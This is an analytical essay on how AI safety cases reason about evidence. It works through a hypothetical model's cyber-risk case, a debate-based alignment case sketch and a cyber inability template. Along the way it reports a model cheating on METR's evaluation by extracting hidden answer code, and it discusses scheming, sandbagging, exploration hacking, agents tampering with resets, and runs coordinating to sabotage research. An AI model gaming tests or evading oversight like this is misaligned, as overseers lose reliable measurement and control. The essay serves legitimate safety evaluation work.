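Bloomfield and Rushby work through a reliability case of a kind that nuclear engineers sometimes write. The first draft goes straight from a test report to a claim about how often the system will fail. They split this step into a measured claim, "passed N tests", and an inference from it that rests on a theory of statistical testing. The split shows that the measured claim is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. They change the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures, and the theory then supports the inference. A system that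 failed once in every 1,000 demands would get through 3,000 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 straight successes are good evidence that a system fails less often than that. The side-claim is that the theory is valid and that the engineers applied it correctly, which requires, among other things, that they picked the test demands at random from the kind that the system will face in use.

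### Which AI evaluations have a theory behind them

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that AI evaluations such as random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks give very low confidence, and that the field needs theories to get "from something measured to something useful". They also want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. Their criticism covers evaluations in general, but some methods come closer to having a theory than others.

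The comparison behind P4 can use an existing theory, the statistics of randomised trials. If the developer decided at random which novices got M, and tested enough of them, this theory shows how far chance could have affected the 7 points. The side-claims are also familiar, for instance that the graders didn't know who had used M. The theory supports a conclusion about similar novices doing the same tasks with M as the testers set it up, but it doesn't extend to P3.

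The reliability calculation also works for AI in some settings. A developer could use it to argue that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations, provided that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. The calculation fails when users are trying to cause harm, because they don't pick prompts at random. An attacker keeps trying prompts until one works and then reuses it, so a prompt that random testing would find once in a million attempts may be the only one he sends.

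Red-teaming deals with attackers more directly, but there is no accepted rule for inferring "there is nothing to find" from "a skilled team found nothing in six weeks". Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous tasks has a milder version of the same problem. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out a model's capabilities. That assumption is at least general enough to test on many models, so it could become a theory. For now, a developer who relies on it has to argue for it in the safety case.

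Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying less on such claims by building a guard, which is simpler software that checks what the AI system does while it runs. Engineers can examine the guard with methods they already trust. A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when it checks that a chemical plant's pressure stays within a limit. It is less clear what a guard for M would look for, because an attacker and someone defending the network can ask the same question about network security.

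### Does the deductive reading help?

Bloomfield and Rushby defend deductive steps because they leave doubts "nowhere to hide". P3 is a good example, since the step from scores to ability looks natural until somebody has to write down what would make it valid. They call their approach *natural language deductivism*, a name the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced as a criticism because she thought this style of argument misrepresents how people reason informally. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride". They agree that the approach doesn't fit every informal argument, but think it suits safety cases. They also accept that their premises are only reasonable or plausible, and that their conclusions are therefore no more certain.

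One objection is that validity is too easy to achieve. M's developer could make the step valid by adding the premise "if M's help was 7 points in the tests, then M could not have added more", but this only repeats the step that the reviewer doubted. Hitchcock notes that any premise that makes an argument valid must rule out at least the combination of true premises and a false conclusion, and this one rules out only that. In his view, the hidden premise that analysts claim to discover is usually a fiction. He prefers to look for a warrant, which has to be general. A reviewer can test "six weeks of competent testing brings out the most a model can do" on other models, but can't do that with a sentence that is only about M. Bloomfield and Rushby's theories are also general, so they meet much of this objection, but the demand for validity alone does not.

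Hitchcock adds that there is usually more than one candidate for the missing rule. M's developer might be relying on the skill of the testers, on the power of fine-tuning, or on a belief that models of M's size can't plan an attack. Each would make the step valid, but each needs different evidence. A reviewer can usefully ask whether any of them is well established.

Another objection is that a deductive layout makes an uncertain argument look like a proof. Once a claim crosses Rushby's threshold, the argument proceeds as if it were true and no longer shows the remaining doubt. Suppose a safety case has 20 independent premises and the reviewer is 99% sure of each. Every one of them might count as settled, but the chance that all 20 are true is only about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize this and estimate confidence separately, after checking the logic. They suggest that 15 to 25 claims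 held with "high" confidence might support only "medium" confidence in the conclusion. A board that sees only that the argument is valid and every premise has passed will be too confident.

Rushby also concedes that where a doubt appears is partly a matter of choice. An author can accept "M can't add more than 7 points" on moderate evidence and then reason deductively. Or the author can accept "M probably can't add more than 7 points", which the same evidence supports strongly, and then take a step that isn't quite valid. The evidence and the risk are the same in both cases. Rushby allows the first and discourages the second on practical grounds, because reviewers can rigorously check deductive steps but not the others.

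That reason is probably enough to justify the rule. It is easier to assign an owner, a test plan and a deadline to a premise than to a vague sense that a step is weak. The rule also addresses Rushby's complaint that Toulmin's approach suits religion or ethics, where people disagree about basic principles, better than engineering. AI safety researchers also disagree about basic matters, including which tests are meaningful, but a developer who follows Rushby has to write a disputed rule down as a premise, so a reviewer who rejects it can say so.

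When the author knows that a step has a gap but can't say what is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a blank side-claim, "something missing here", with no evidence under it. M's developer doesn't need one for P3, because it can state exactly what it would like to be true. It might well need one beside P2, because nobody can list attacks that are still unknown.

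## Conceptual, normative and empirical premises

Once an author has written down each doubtful step as a premise, somebody has to work out what would settle it. More testing might settle a dispute about P3 (that the tests show the most M can do), but not one about P6 (that help below the margin is acceptable), because two people can agree on how many extra attacks M will cause and still disagree about whether that is too many.

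- A *conceptual* premise depends on what its words mean or how its concepts are drawn. People settle it by stating a definition or by working out what follows from one.
- An *empirical* premise depends on how the world is. People settle it by observation, as far as they can settle it at all.
- A *normative* premise is about what is acceptable, permitted or worth its cost. Somebody with legitimate authority has to decide it.

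The regulator's decision on a normative premise fixes what the developer may rely on, but people can still think that the regulator chose badly.

| Premise | Main kind | What would settle it | What else is mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: what "meaningful help" means | Conceptual | The developer states a definition | Why the margin is 10 points and not 5 |
| P2: the list covers the attacks that matter | Empirical | Records of real break-ins | Which attacks "matter" |
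| P3: the tests show the most M can do | Empirical | Further attempts to get more out of M | Whether M with added tools is still M |
| P4: M's help stayed below the margin | Empirical | The scores | What counts as a success |
| P5: nobody will draw more out of M | Empirical | What users do after release | Whether a retrained copy is still M |
| P6: help below the margin is acceptable | Normative | A decision by the regulator | How much damage the attacks do |

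Sorting the premises by type makes it harder to settle one by the wrong method. Suppose M's help had measured 13 points. The developer could make P4 true by raising the margin in P1 to 15. The new definition wouldn't be false, but M would be just as dangerous as before. P6 would then have to cover help of up to 15 points, which the regulator might not accept.

### Truth by definition

The distinction between conceptual and empirical premises comes from an older one between *analytic* and *synthetic* sentences. In the cautious version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, a person can know that an analytic sentence, such as "Vixens are female foxes", is true just by knowing what its words mean. "A vixen lives under the shed" is synthetic, because someone who understands the words still has to look under the shed to know that it is true.

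Rudolf Carnap, in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), described how people who want to talk about a new kind of thing first set up a *linguistic framework*, a system of new ways of speaking with its own rules. *Internal* questions, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on Carnap's desk, arise within the framework, and people answer them by logic or observation. *External* questions, such as whether the world of physical things is real, are about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought that people who ask an external question usually face a practical choice about whether to adopt the framework.

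P1 sets up a very small framework in which "does M give meaningful help?" has a definite answer, no, because 7 is less than 10. A reviewer who asks whether 10 points is *really* the threshold for meaningful help is asking an external question, which the developer can't answer from the test report. The developer can only argue that the definition is useful, perhaps because smaller gains are hard to tell from chance.

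In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) denied that anybody had found a line between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of facts. He called the belief in a fundamental division between them one of two "ill founded" dogmas, and argued that the usual explanations of it are circular. Suppose someone says that "vixens are female foxes" is true by meaning alone because "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. Asked what makes them synonyms, they answer that swapping one for the other could never turn a truth into a falsehood. But "could never" has to mean more than "never does", and it is hard to explain the difference without relying on truth by meaning again.

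The objection matters in practice because people revise definitions as they learn more. If a year of data shows that gains of 7 points lead to many break-ins, the developer may cut the margin to 5 points. It could describe this as discovering what meaningful help is, or as adopting a new definition. Carnap accepted that scientists revise their definitions, but he would have called the change a move to another framework.

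According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction*, Quine's objection to the distinction has some force against ordinary and scientific language, and Carnap never produced a general definition of "analytic" that would fit every constructed language. But the objection doesn't apply to the definitions Carnap gave for particular languages he built. Even Quine accepted that an explicitly stipulated definition creates a synonym. Most philosophers think Quine refuted Carnap's division between internal and external questions, but Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms don't affect its central points.

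P1 is true by stipulation within the safety case, which is all the safety case needs, so nobody has to test it. But the stipulation does not apply outside the document. If the company says in a press release that M gives attackers "no meaningful help", readers will take the words in their ordinary sense, and in that sense the claim may be false.

Quine later accepted a modest kind of analyticity, in which a sentence is analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. Few sentences about AI safety would meet this standard, because people learned terms such as "scheming" from different papers that define them differently. An author who doesn't define such a term can't assume that readers understand it the same way.

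### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers credits Carnap with the view that many important disputes are only about words, though he thinks fewer of them are than Carnap did. His test for identifying them starts from a story by William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People who see that "going round" has two meanings have nothing left to argue about. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

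The test in Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute. As a rough check, agreeing that the new sentence is true should lead them to agree on the old one, and so should agreeing that it is false.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

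If the new sentence contains another unclear word, the parties repeat the test. Chalmers offers the test as a rule of thumb, and it has an exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

The word "safe" comes close to that exception. Suppose M's developer says that M is safe and a group of hospitals says that it isn't. When both sides stop using the word, they agree that M will add about 700 successful attacks for every 10,000 attempts. But the hospitals say that nobody should release a product with that effect, and the developer says that M's benefits justify it. They now disagree about what a company *should* do, and they may be unable to restate that disagreement without the word "should". Chalmers lists some moral uses of "ought" among his candidates for *bedrock* concepts, where a real dispute can continue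 although nobody can restate it in other terms. He adds that some philosophers would call even this dispute verbal. A regulator needn't take a side on whether it is verbal, since on either view more testing won't end the argument and somebody has to decide.

Two parties can also accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The developer and the regulator might both accept "M is safe", but the developer means that M adds little risk of cyberattack, while the regulator means that it is also suitable for children. This is probably more dangerous than an open dispute, because people who think they agree see no reason to apply the test. The test is therefore worth applying to agreed premises too.

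Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal declares it over. A developer therefore has a motive to describe awkward objections as semantic. Under Chalmers's test, the developer would have to show that no disagreement remains when both sides stop using the disputed word. Chalmers also points out that a dispute about words can have serious consequences when a law or a contract uses them. If a statute bans models that give criminals "material assistance", a court may have to decide whether 7 points is material, even if everyone accepts the test results.

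### "Honest" and "scheming"

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed safety case sketches for a very capable AI system, defines honesty as outputting correct answers. This differs from what most people mean by the word, since they wouldn't call a witness dishonest for sincerely misremembering the colour of a car.

Suppose an AI system recommends the worse of two training methods because its data contained an error. One researcher says that the system was dishonest and another says that it wasn't. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label, so let *honest-1* mean "gives correct answers" and *honest-2* mean "doesn't assert what it takes to be false". If the researchers agree that the system failed to be honest-1 and that nothing suggests it failed to be honest-2, their dispute was verbal. They might still have a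 real disagreement about which property a safety case needs. An honest-2 system could do a great deal of damage by mistake, and an honest-1 system could still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, for instance by reporting only the one experiment in ten that worked.

Buhl and colleagues don't always keep to their definition. They suggest future work on a form of debate that aims for honesty *instead of* correctness, which makes no sense if the two are the same. The inconsistency does little harm there, but a reviewer of a finished safety case would have to check which sense each premise used.

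A model is *scheming*, roughly, if it hides its aims while pursuing them. Two reviewers might disagree about whether a model that does badly on a test of its ability to sabotage software is scheming, because one of them thinks a model can't scheme unless it has lasting aims of its own. They can ask, without using the word, whether the model would score higher if a high score led to its release, or whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. If they expect different answers to any such question, they have found something to investigate. Otherwise, they probably disagree only about the word.

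Chalmers's broader advice is to ask what role people want a concept to play and what can play that role, instead of asking what something really is. Buhl and colleagues take much the same approach to scheming, which they call a fuzzy notion. Their argument requires evidence that the model isn't passing up reward during training to keep some behaviour hidden. They think this problem is better defined, and that a developer could solve it without settling what scheming is.

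### Three values for one model

Even a measurement can depend on a definition. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

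Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
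|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The 11.3-hour value would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. If the value is 270 hours, Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tests are reliable.

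Two people could watch the recordings of every attempt, agree on everything Sol did, and still report values that differ by a factor of more than 20 because they disagree about what to count. If they stop using the word "cheating", they may find that they also disagree about whether Sol could have finished the tasks without the shortcuts. METR could investigate this empirical question by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

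The best scoring rule depends on what the score is for. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when judging whether Sol could replace a programmer, since an employer wouldn't accept the work. It is more questionable when assessing the risk of cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a computer system and using it to read hidden files is very close to what an attacker does.

Settling on a rule for scoring cheating wouldn't remove the ordinary uncertainty, since the interval under METR's usual rule still runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR also had to detect the cheating before it could score it, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

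METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. If the other evidence is sound, a board could rely on METR's judgement without choosing among the three scoring rules.

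M's safety case could have the same problem. Suppose novices succeeded in 12% of attempts without M and properly succeeded in 19% with it, and that in another 5% of the attempts with M, the model found an answer file somebody had left on the test server.

- If the extra attempts count as failures, M's help is 19 − 12 = 7 points.
- If the testers discard them, the success rate is 19 out of 95, or 20%, and M's help is 8 points.
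- If they count as successes, the rate is 24% and M's help is 12 points.

P4 is true under two of these rules and false under the other. The developer should therefore write the scoring rule into P1 before the tests begin. If it chooses the rule after seeing the results, a reviewer can't tell whether M passed because of its behavior or because of the choice of rule.

### A safety case built on debate

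The argument about M is that it can't do much harm. An *alignment* safety case is for a system that could, and its author has to show that the system won't do so of its own accord. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

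People may not be able to judge the agent's work directly, so the company trains it through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a claim simple enough for a judge to assess, and the systems earn reward according to the result. The judge is usually a model trained to imitate human judges. This setup is meant to make honesty, in the sense of giving correct answers, the best strategy for both systems.

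The developer would have to defend four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because the company keeps training the system.
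4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims limit the error rate at the end of training, the third extends a limit to the period of use, and the fourth connects it to safety. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, making about 10 errors. If sabotaging a paper takes at least 50 well-chosen bad actions, 10 errors aren't enough. But if the 1% is only an average over many runs, the agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take all 50 bad actions in the fifth. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument works only if separate runs can't coordinate. Resetting the data centre is supposed to prevent coordination, though they note that an agent might interfere with the reset.

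Each key claim rests on premises of several kinds.

| Claim | Definition | Theoretical conjecture | Empirical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium | How close counts as "approximate" | Realistic training can find the equilibrium | Training has levelled off, and the debaters haven't held back |
| 2. Few errors | "Honest" means correct | A single line of debate gives the same answer as a complete one | Human judges, and the models that imitate them, make few systematic errors |
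| 3. No drift | What counts as one action | Continued training keeps the error rate down | The company retrains often enough and has set it up properly |
| 4. Low stakes | What counts as an "unacceptable outcome" | The limit on errors also limits the harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the data centre is secure |

The conjectures are conceptual premises that need a proof. Carnap would have counted a mathematical theorem as analytic, but a developer can't make one true by stipulating it. For claim 1, the available theory shows that computers can quickly solve certain games simpler than debate, which Buhl and colleagues call weak evidence. A proof might also leave the practical question open, since a method that works in theory can take too long to run.

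Claim 2 depends on a comparison with a complete debate, which would follow every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of each line, and would be too large to run. The conjecture is that skilled debaters who follow a single line will reach the same result, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who is better. The conjecture fails if a debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither side has enough computing power to find. The prover–estimator design is meant to prevent this, but it also assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Even the complete debate might not find the truth, because a debater could use the same term in different senses in different places without any judge noticing.

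The empirical support is also limited. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it hasn't done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. The latter settings may be more relevant, because a superhuman system's advantage would lie mostly in its ability rather than in extra information.

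Buhl and colleagues leave two of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend when an author knows something is missing. One box is for evidence that the main danger in claim 1 is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues describe this claim as mostly a hunch. The other box is for evidence of stability. Instability may matter less for safety, because the prover–estimator system does not answer unstable questions.

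They list five areas of open problems:

- Debate methods need to avoid obfuscated arguments, run efficiently, and do without the assumption of stability.
- Researchers need to test debate in practice. Most past experiments used one dataset and simple debates with few levels of argument.
- Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't exploration hacking, or how serious the problem is.
- The argument doesn't cover high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be catastrophic and retraining would come too late.
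- It is unclear how far honest answers lead to well-behaved *actions*.

The last problem arises partly from the definition. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as correctness, which a debate about whether a claim is true could plausibly reward. They must then show separately that a system with this property is safe to use. In 2025 they concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch, but hoped that better techniques would change this.

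### Who decides what counts as a hazard

Buhl and colleagues use the term "unacceptable outcome" in their fourth claim without saying where the threshold lies. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases generally for this sort of gap. They find that authors disagree about which hazards to include. Some count only catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, while others include helping someone to build a weapon. If a developer has given a model the wrong goal, Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions, and "If so, who decides?"

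Chalmers's test helps with the part of the disagreement that is about how to use the word "hazard". Two authors could end that part by using different words for small and large harms. They would still disagree about the normative question of which harms a developer must prevent before release.

Feakins and colleagues' broader criticism is that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. This applies less well to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues present as the first detailed AI safety case sketch to use theory about training as its central evidence, supported by test results. The argument covers how the company trains the system and keeps correcting it during use. A safety engineer would still want to know why the company chose to build an agent with these abilities, and what it did earlier in training to make sabotage less likely.

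To judge whether a risk is acceptable, Feakins and colleagues use a principle from British safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company responsible reduces the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It documents the remaining risk, and a *risk owner* decides whether to accept it.

ALARP would change P6. Suppose a monitoring system would prevent 300 of the 700 extra attacks, each of which does £10,000 of damage, for a benefit of £3 million. Under ALARP, the developer would have to install the system if it cost £2 million, even though M's help is already below the margin. If it cost £60 million, 20 times the benefit, the developer could probably decline. Under P6 as it stands, the developer could stop at 7 points in either case.

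The costs and the number of attacks are empirical, but someone has to choose how much more than the benefit a company must be willing to spend before the cost counts as "grossly disproportionate". The principle is also difficult to apply to the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, so the developer could never stop reducing it. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, which is a much harder normative premise than P6.

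ALARP also does not settle who has the authority to decide. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers should all help set the level of risk they will tolerate, but they also make the risk owner responsible for accepting the remaining risk. For a nuclear plant, the law mostly defines how these roles fit together. For M, the risk owner would presumably be the developer, although other people would suffer most of the attacks.

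## Settling a disputed empirical premise

When the disputed premise is an empirical one, such as P3 (that the tests show the most M can do) or P4 (that M's help stayed below the margin in the tests), the developer and the reviewer can agree on how to collect the evidence before either of them knows the result. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the wording, so that both sides are arguing about the same sentence.
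2. List the ways the premise could be false.
3. For each way, name an observation that would be likely if the premise were false in that way and unlikely if it were true.
4. Make the observation.
5. Compare the result with a threshold that depends on the cost of a mistake.

### P4 and the cost of a mistake

P4 can be either a report on the attempts that the testers watched or a claim about novices like the ones tested. If it is a report, M's help was 19 − 12 = 7 points, and only a scoring error could make P4 false. (The wording has to include the scoring rule, as METR's three values for one model show.) If it is a claim about similar novices, the developer may have been lucky with the people it recruited. The safety case needs this second claim because the attackers will be different people.

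Suppose 300 novices each made one attempt without M, and another 300 each made one attempt with it. The usual formula for chance variation then gives a 95% confidence range of 1 to 13 points for M's true help. This range extends above the 10-point margin, so P4 is still open. With 1,200 novices in each group, the range shrinks to 4.1 to 9.9 points, and P4 passes. But if the reviewer asks for 99% confidence, the same data give a range of 3.2 to 10.8 points, and P4 fails.

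Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that choosing between 95% and 99% confidence is partly an ethical decision. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*.

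The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should only assign probabilities and shouldn't accept or reject anything. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding how to act with deciding what to believe. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's defenders haven't refuted either objection. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's reasoning, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

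A safety case is closer to that last situation. The board has to act, so it must choose a threshold even if it accepts Levi's distinction. If the testers follow Jeffrey and report only a probability, the board still has to decide whether that probability is high enough. It seems better for the board to choose the threshold openly than for a tester to set it by using 95% out of habit.

The board can work out a threshold from two costs. Suppose that releasing M when P3 is false would do £20 million of damage, and that holding M back when P3 is true would waste £1 million. If *p* is the probability that P3 is true:

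expected cost of releasing = (1 − *p*) × £20 million

expected cost of holding back = *p* × £1 million

Releasing M is cheaper only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the damage were £2 million, the threshold would be 2/3, or about 67%. These thresholds are calculated by counting a pound lost by the developer as equal to a pound lost by a hospital. A board could reasonably set a higher threshold because the hospital didn't choose to take the risk.

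### Which premise to argue first

The developer can't test everything at once. Imagine a version of M's safety case in which the reviewer gives P2, P4 and P5 a probability of 0.99 each, and P3 a probability of 0.70. If the four premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68

| What the developer does | All four true, if independent | All four true, without assuming independence |
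|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Raises P3 from 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Makes one of the strong premises certain | 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Work on P3 is clearly the better use of the developer's time, even if it costs a good deal more.

The last column needs no assumption about how the premises are related. The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.33, so the chance that all four are true is at least 0.67. That chance also can't exceed 0.70, the probability of the weakest premise. Independence hardly matters when one premise is much weaker than the rest, but it matters a lot when many premises are slightly doubtful. For twenty premises at 0.95 each, the chance that all are true is 0.36 if they are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 0.95 without that assumption.

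AI safety researchers sometimes call a premise *load-bearing* when the argument fails without it. Such premises often enter a discussion as quick replies to objections. For example, if a reviewer worries that attackers will connect M to new tools, the developer might answer that identity checks will keep out most attackers and monitoring will catch the rest. The argument now depends on both claims, so the developer should add them to the list of premises, especially if many people would doubt them.

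A long list of premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is. Somebody who wants that result can divide the argument into ten stages, give each a reasonable-sounding probability of 0.8, and multiply them to get 0.11. This is the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The probability of each stage should be estimated assuming that the earlier stages went well, which often makes it higher. For instance, if the testers did find everything that M can do, users will have less left to discover, so P5 is more likely. People also hesitate to give a probability of 0.99 even when they should, and they forget that a conclusion can be true for other reasons. The chance that M is harmless could therefore be higher than 0.68.

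### Testing P3

"The tests show the most M can do" is too broad to test, because nobody can try every possible use of M. The developer could replace it with "nothing a novice could do with $1,000 and several weeks would have raised M's help to 10 points on the day of the test". This narrower P3 fits the people the safety case is about. It could still be false in several ways, and the developer has to rule out these relevant alternatives.

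| How P3 could be false | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The testers lacked a tool that novices can get | A second team uses other tools and scores higher |
| The testers stopped too early | M's scores were still rising in the last week |
| The novices used M badly | Novices with a week's training in using M do much better |
| M recognised the tests and held back | M's scores jump after fine-tuning on a few solved tasks |

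Suppose the reviewer starts at 0.70, and the developer hires a second team to spend a month on M with different tools. If P3 is true, the team will report help below 10 points 90% of the time. (It won't do so every time, because scores vary by chance.) If P3 is false, the team will still report help below 10 points 30% of the time, because it will miss whatever the first team missed. If the team does report a result below 10 points, Bayes' rule gives:

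(0.70 × 0.9) ÷ (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 0.875

If the team raises M's help to 10 points or more, the probability of P3 falls to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.21) = 0.25. The developer has to accept that risk to gain anything from the test, because the reviewer has no reason to be persuaded by a good result if the developer would have dismissed a bad one as a fluke.

A probability of 0.875 is still below the 95% threshold. If a third team also finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.955, which is just enough, but only if the third team's mistakes are independent of the second's. A third team with the same tools and ideas would raise it very little.

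If M works alone on a set of harder tasks and fails all 150 attempts, the developer still can't conclude that M is unable to do them. By the arithmetic from the nuclear reliability case, a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail 150 times in a row in about 5% of such tests (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out success rates above about 2%, with 95% confidence, but gives little evidence about lower rates. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) An attacker who ran M 10,000 times might still succeed 200 times.

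As in the nuclear case, the attempts must also be a fair sample. If the 150 attempts were 15 runs at each of ten tasks, they provide little evidence about an eleventh task.

### The cyber inability template of 2024

The $1,000 budget comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which set out a full inability argument about cyberattacks when the most capable models were much weaker than today's. It divided the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into progressively narrower claims.

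| Level | What the developer claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | For novel attacks, monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and a plan for withdrawing the model quickly |
| Risk models | The model can't, for example, raise a non-expert with some technical skill to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Threat research and outside review |
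| Proxy tasks | A model that fails certain hacking puzzles couldn't give that help in reality | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion |
| Evaluation | The model scored below the threshold, and the testers brought out its abilities | Scores, independent review, records of the testers' methods, and fine-tuning |

Unlike P1, their threshold is whether the model raises a person to the next tier of attacker. One of these tiers, the apprentice, covers people with one to three years of professional experience and less skilled hackers for hire.

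The template shows two levels of the argument but leaves them out of scope. The first is the top claim, that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. The second divides that risk into areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and claims that these areas cover everything important and that the risks together are still acceptable. The template also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, because the paper treats that as a normative question, so it doesn't settle premises like P6 (that help below the margin is acceptable).

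Goemans and colleagues assumed three claims about completeness without giving evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all the attacks that matter. They call this logically true because the two are opposites, but their definitions don't quite make them so. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has tried fits neither definition. The developer could fix this by defining "novel" as "not conventional".

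The other two assumptions are empirical, so changing a definition can't fix them. The first is that the only things to check about the proxy tasks are the choice of tasks and the scoring threshold. The second is that misleadingly low scores are mainly caused by insufficient effort from the testers and by *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. The second assumption supports the template's version of P3, and a developer using the template today would need to argue for that assumption.

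Goemans and colleagues recognised some of these limits. They noted that evaluators might choose tasks the model does badly on, that some attackers keep their best methods secret, and that the template treats each claim as true once it has support. They suggested adding probabilities later. They also called sandbagging hypothetical and thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

### Cyber inability at the end of 2026

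An inability argument about cyberattacks is now very hard to make for the strongest models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities but not whether the public versions would refuse such tasks.

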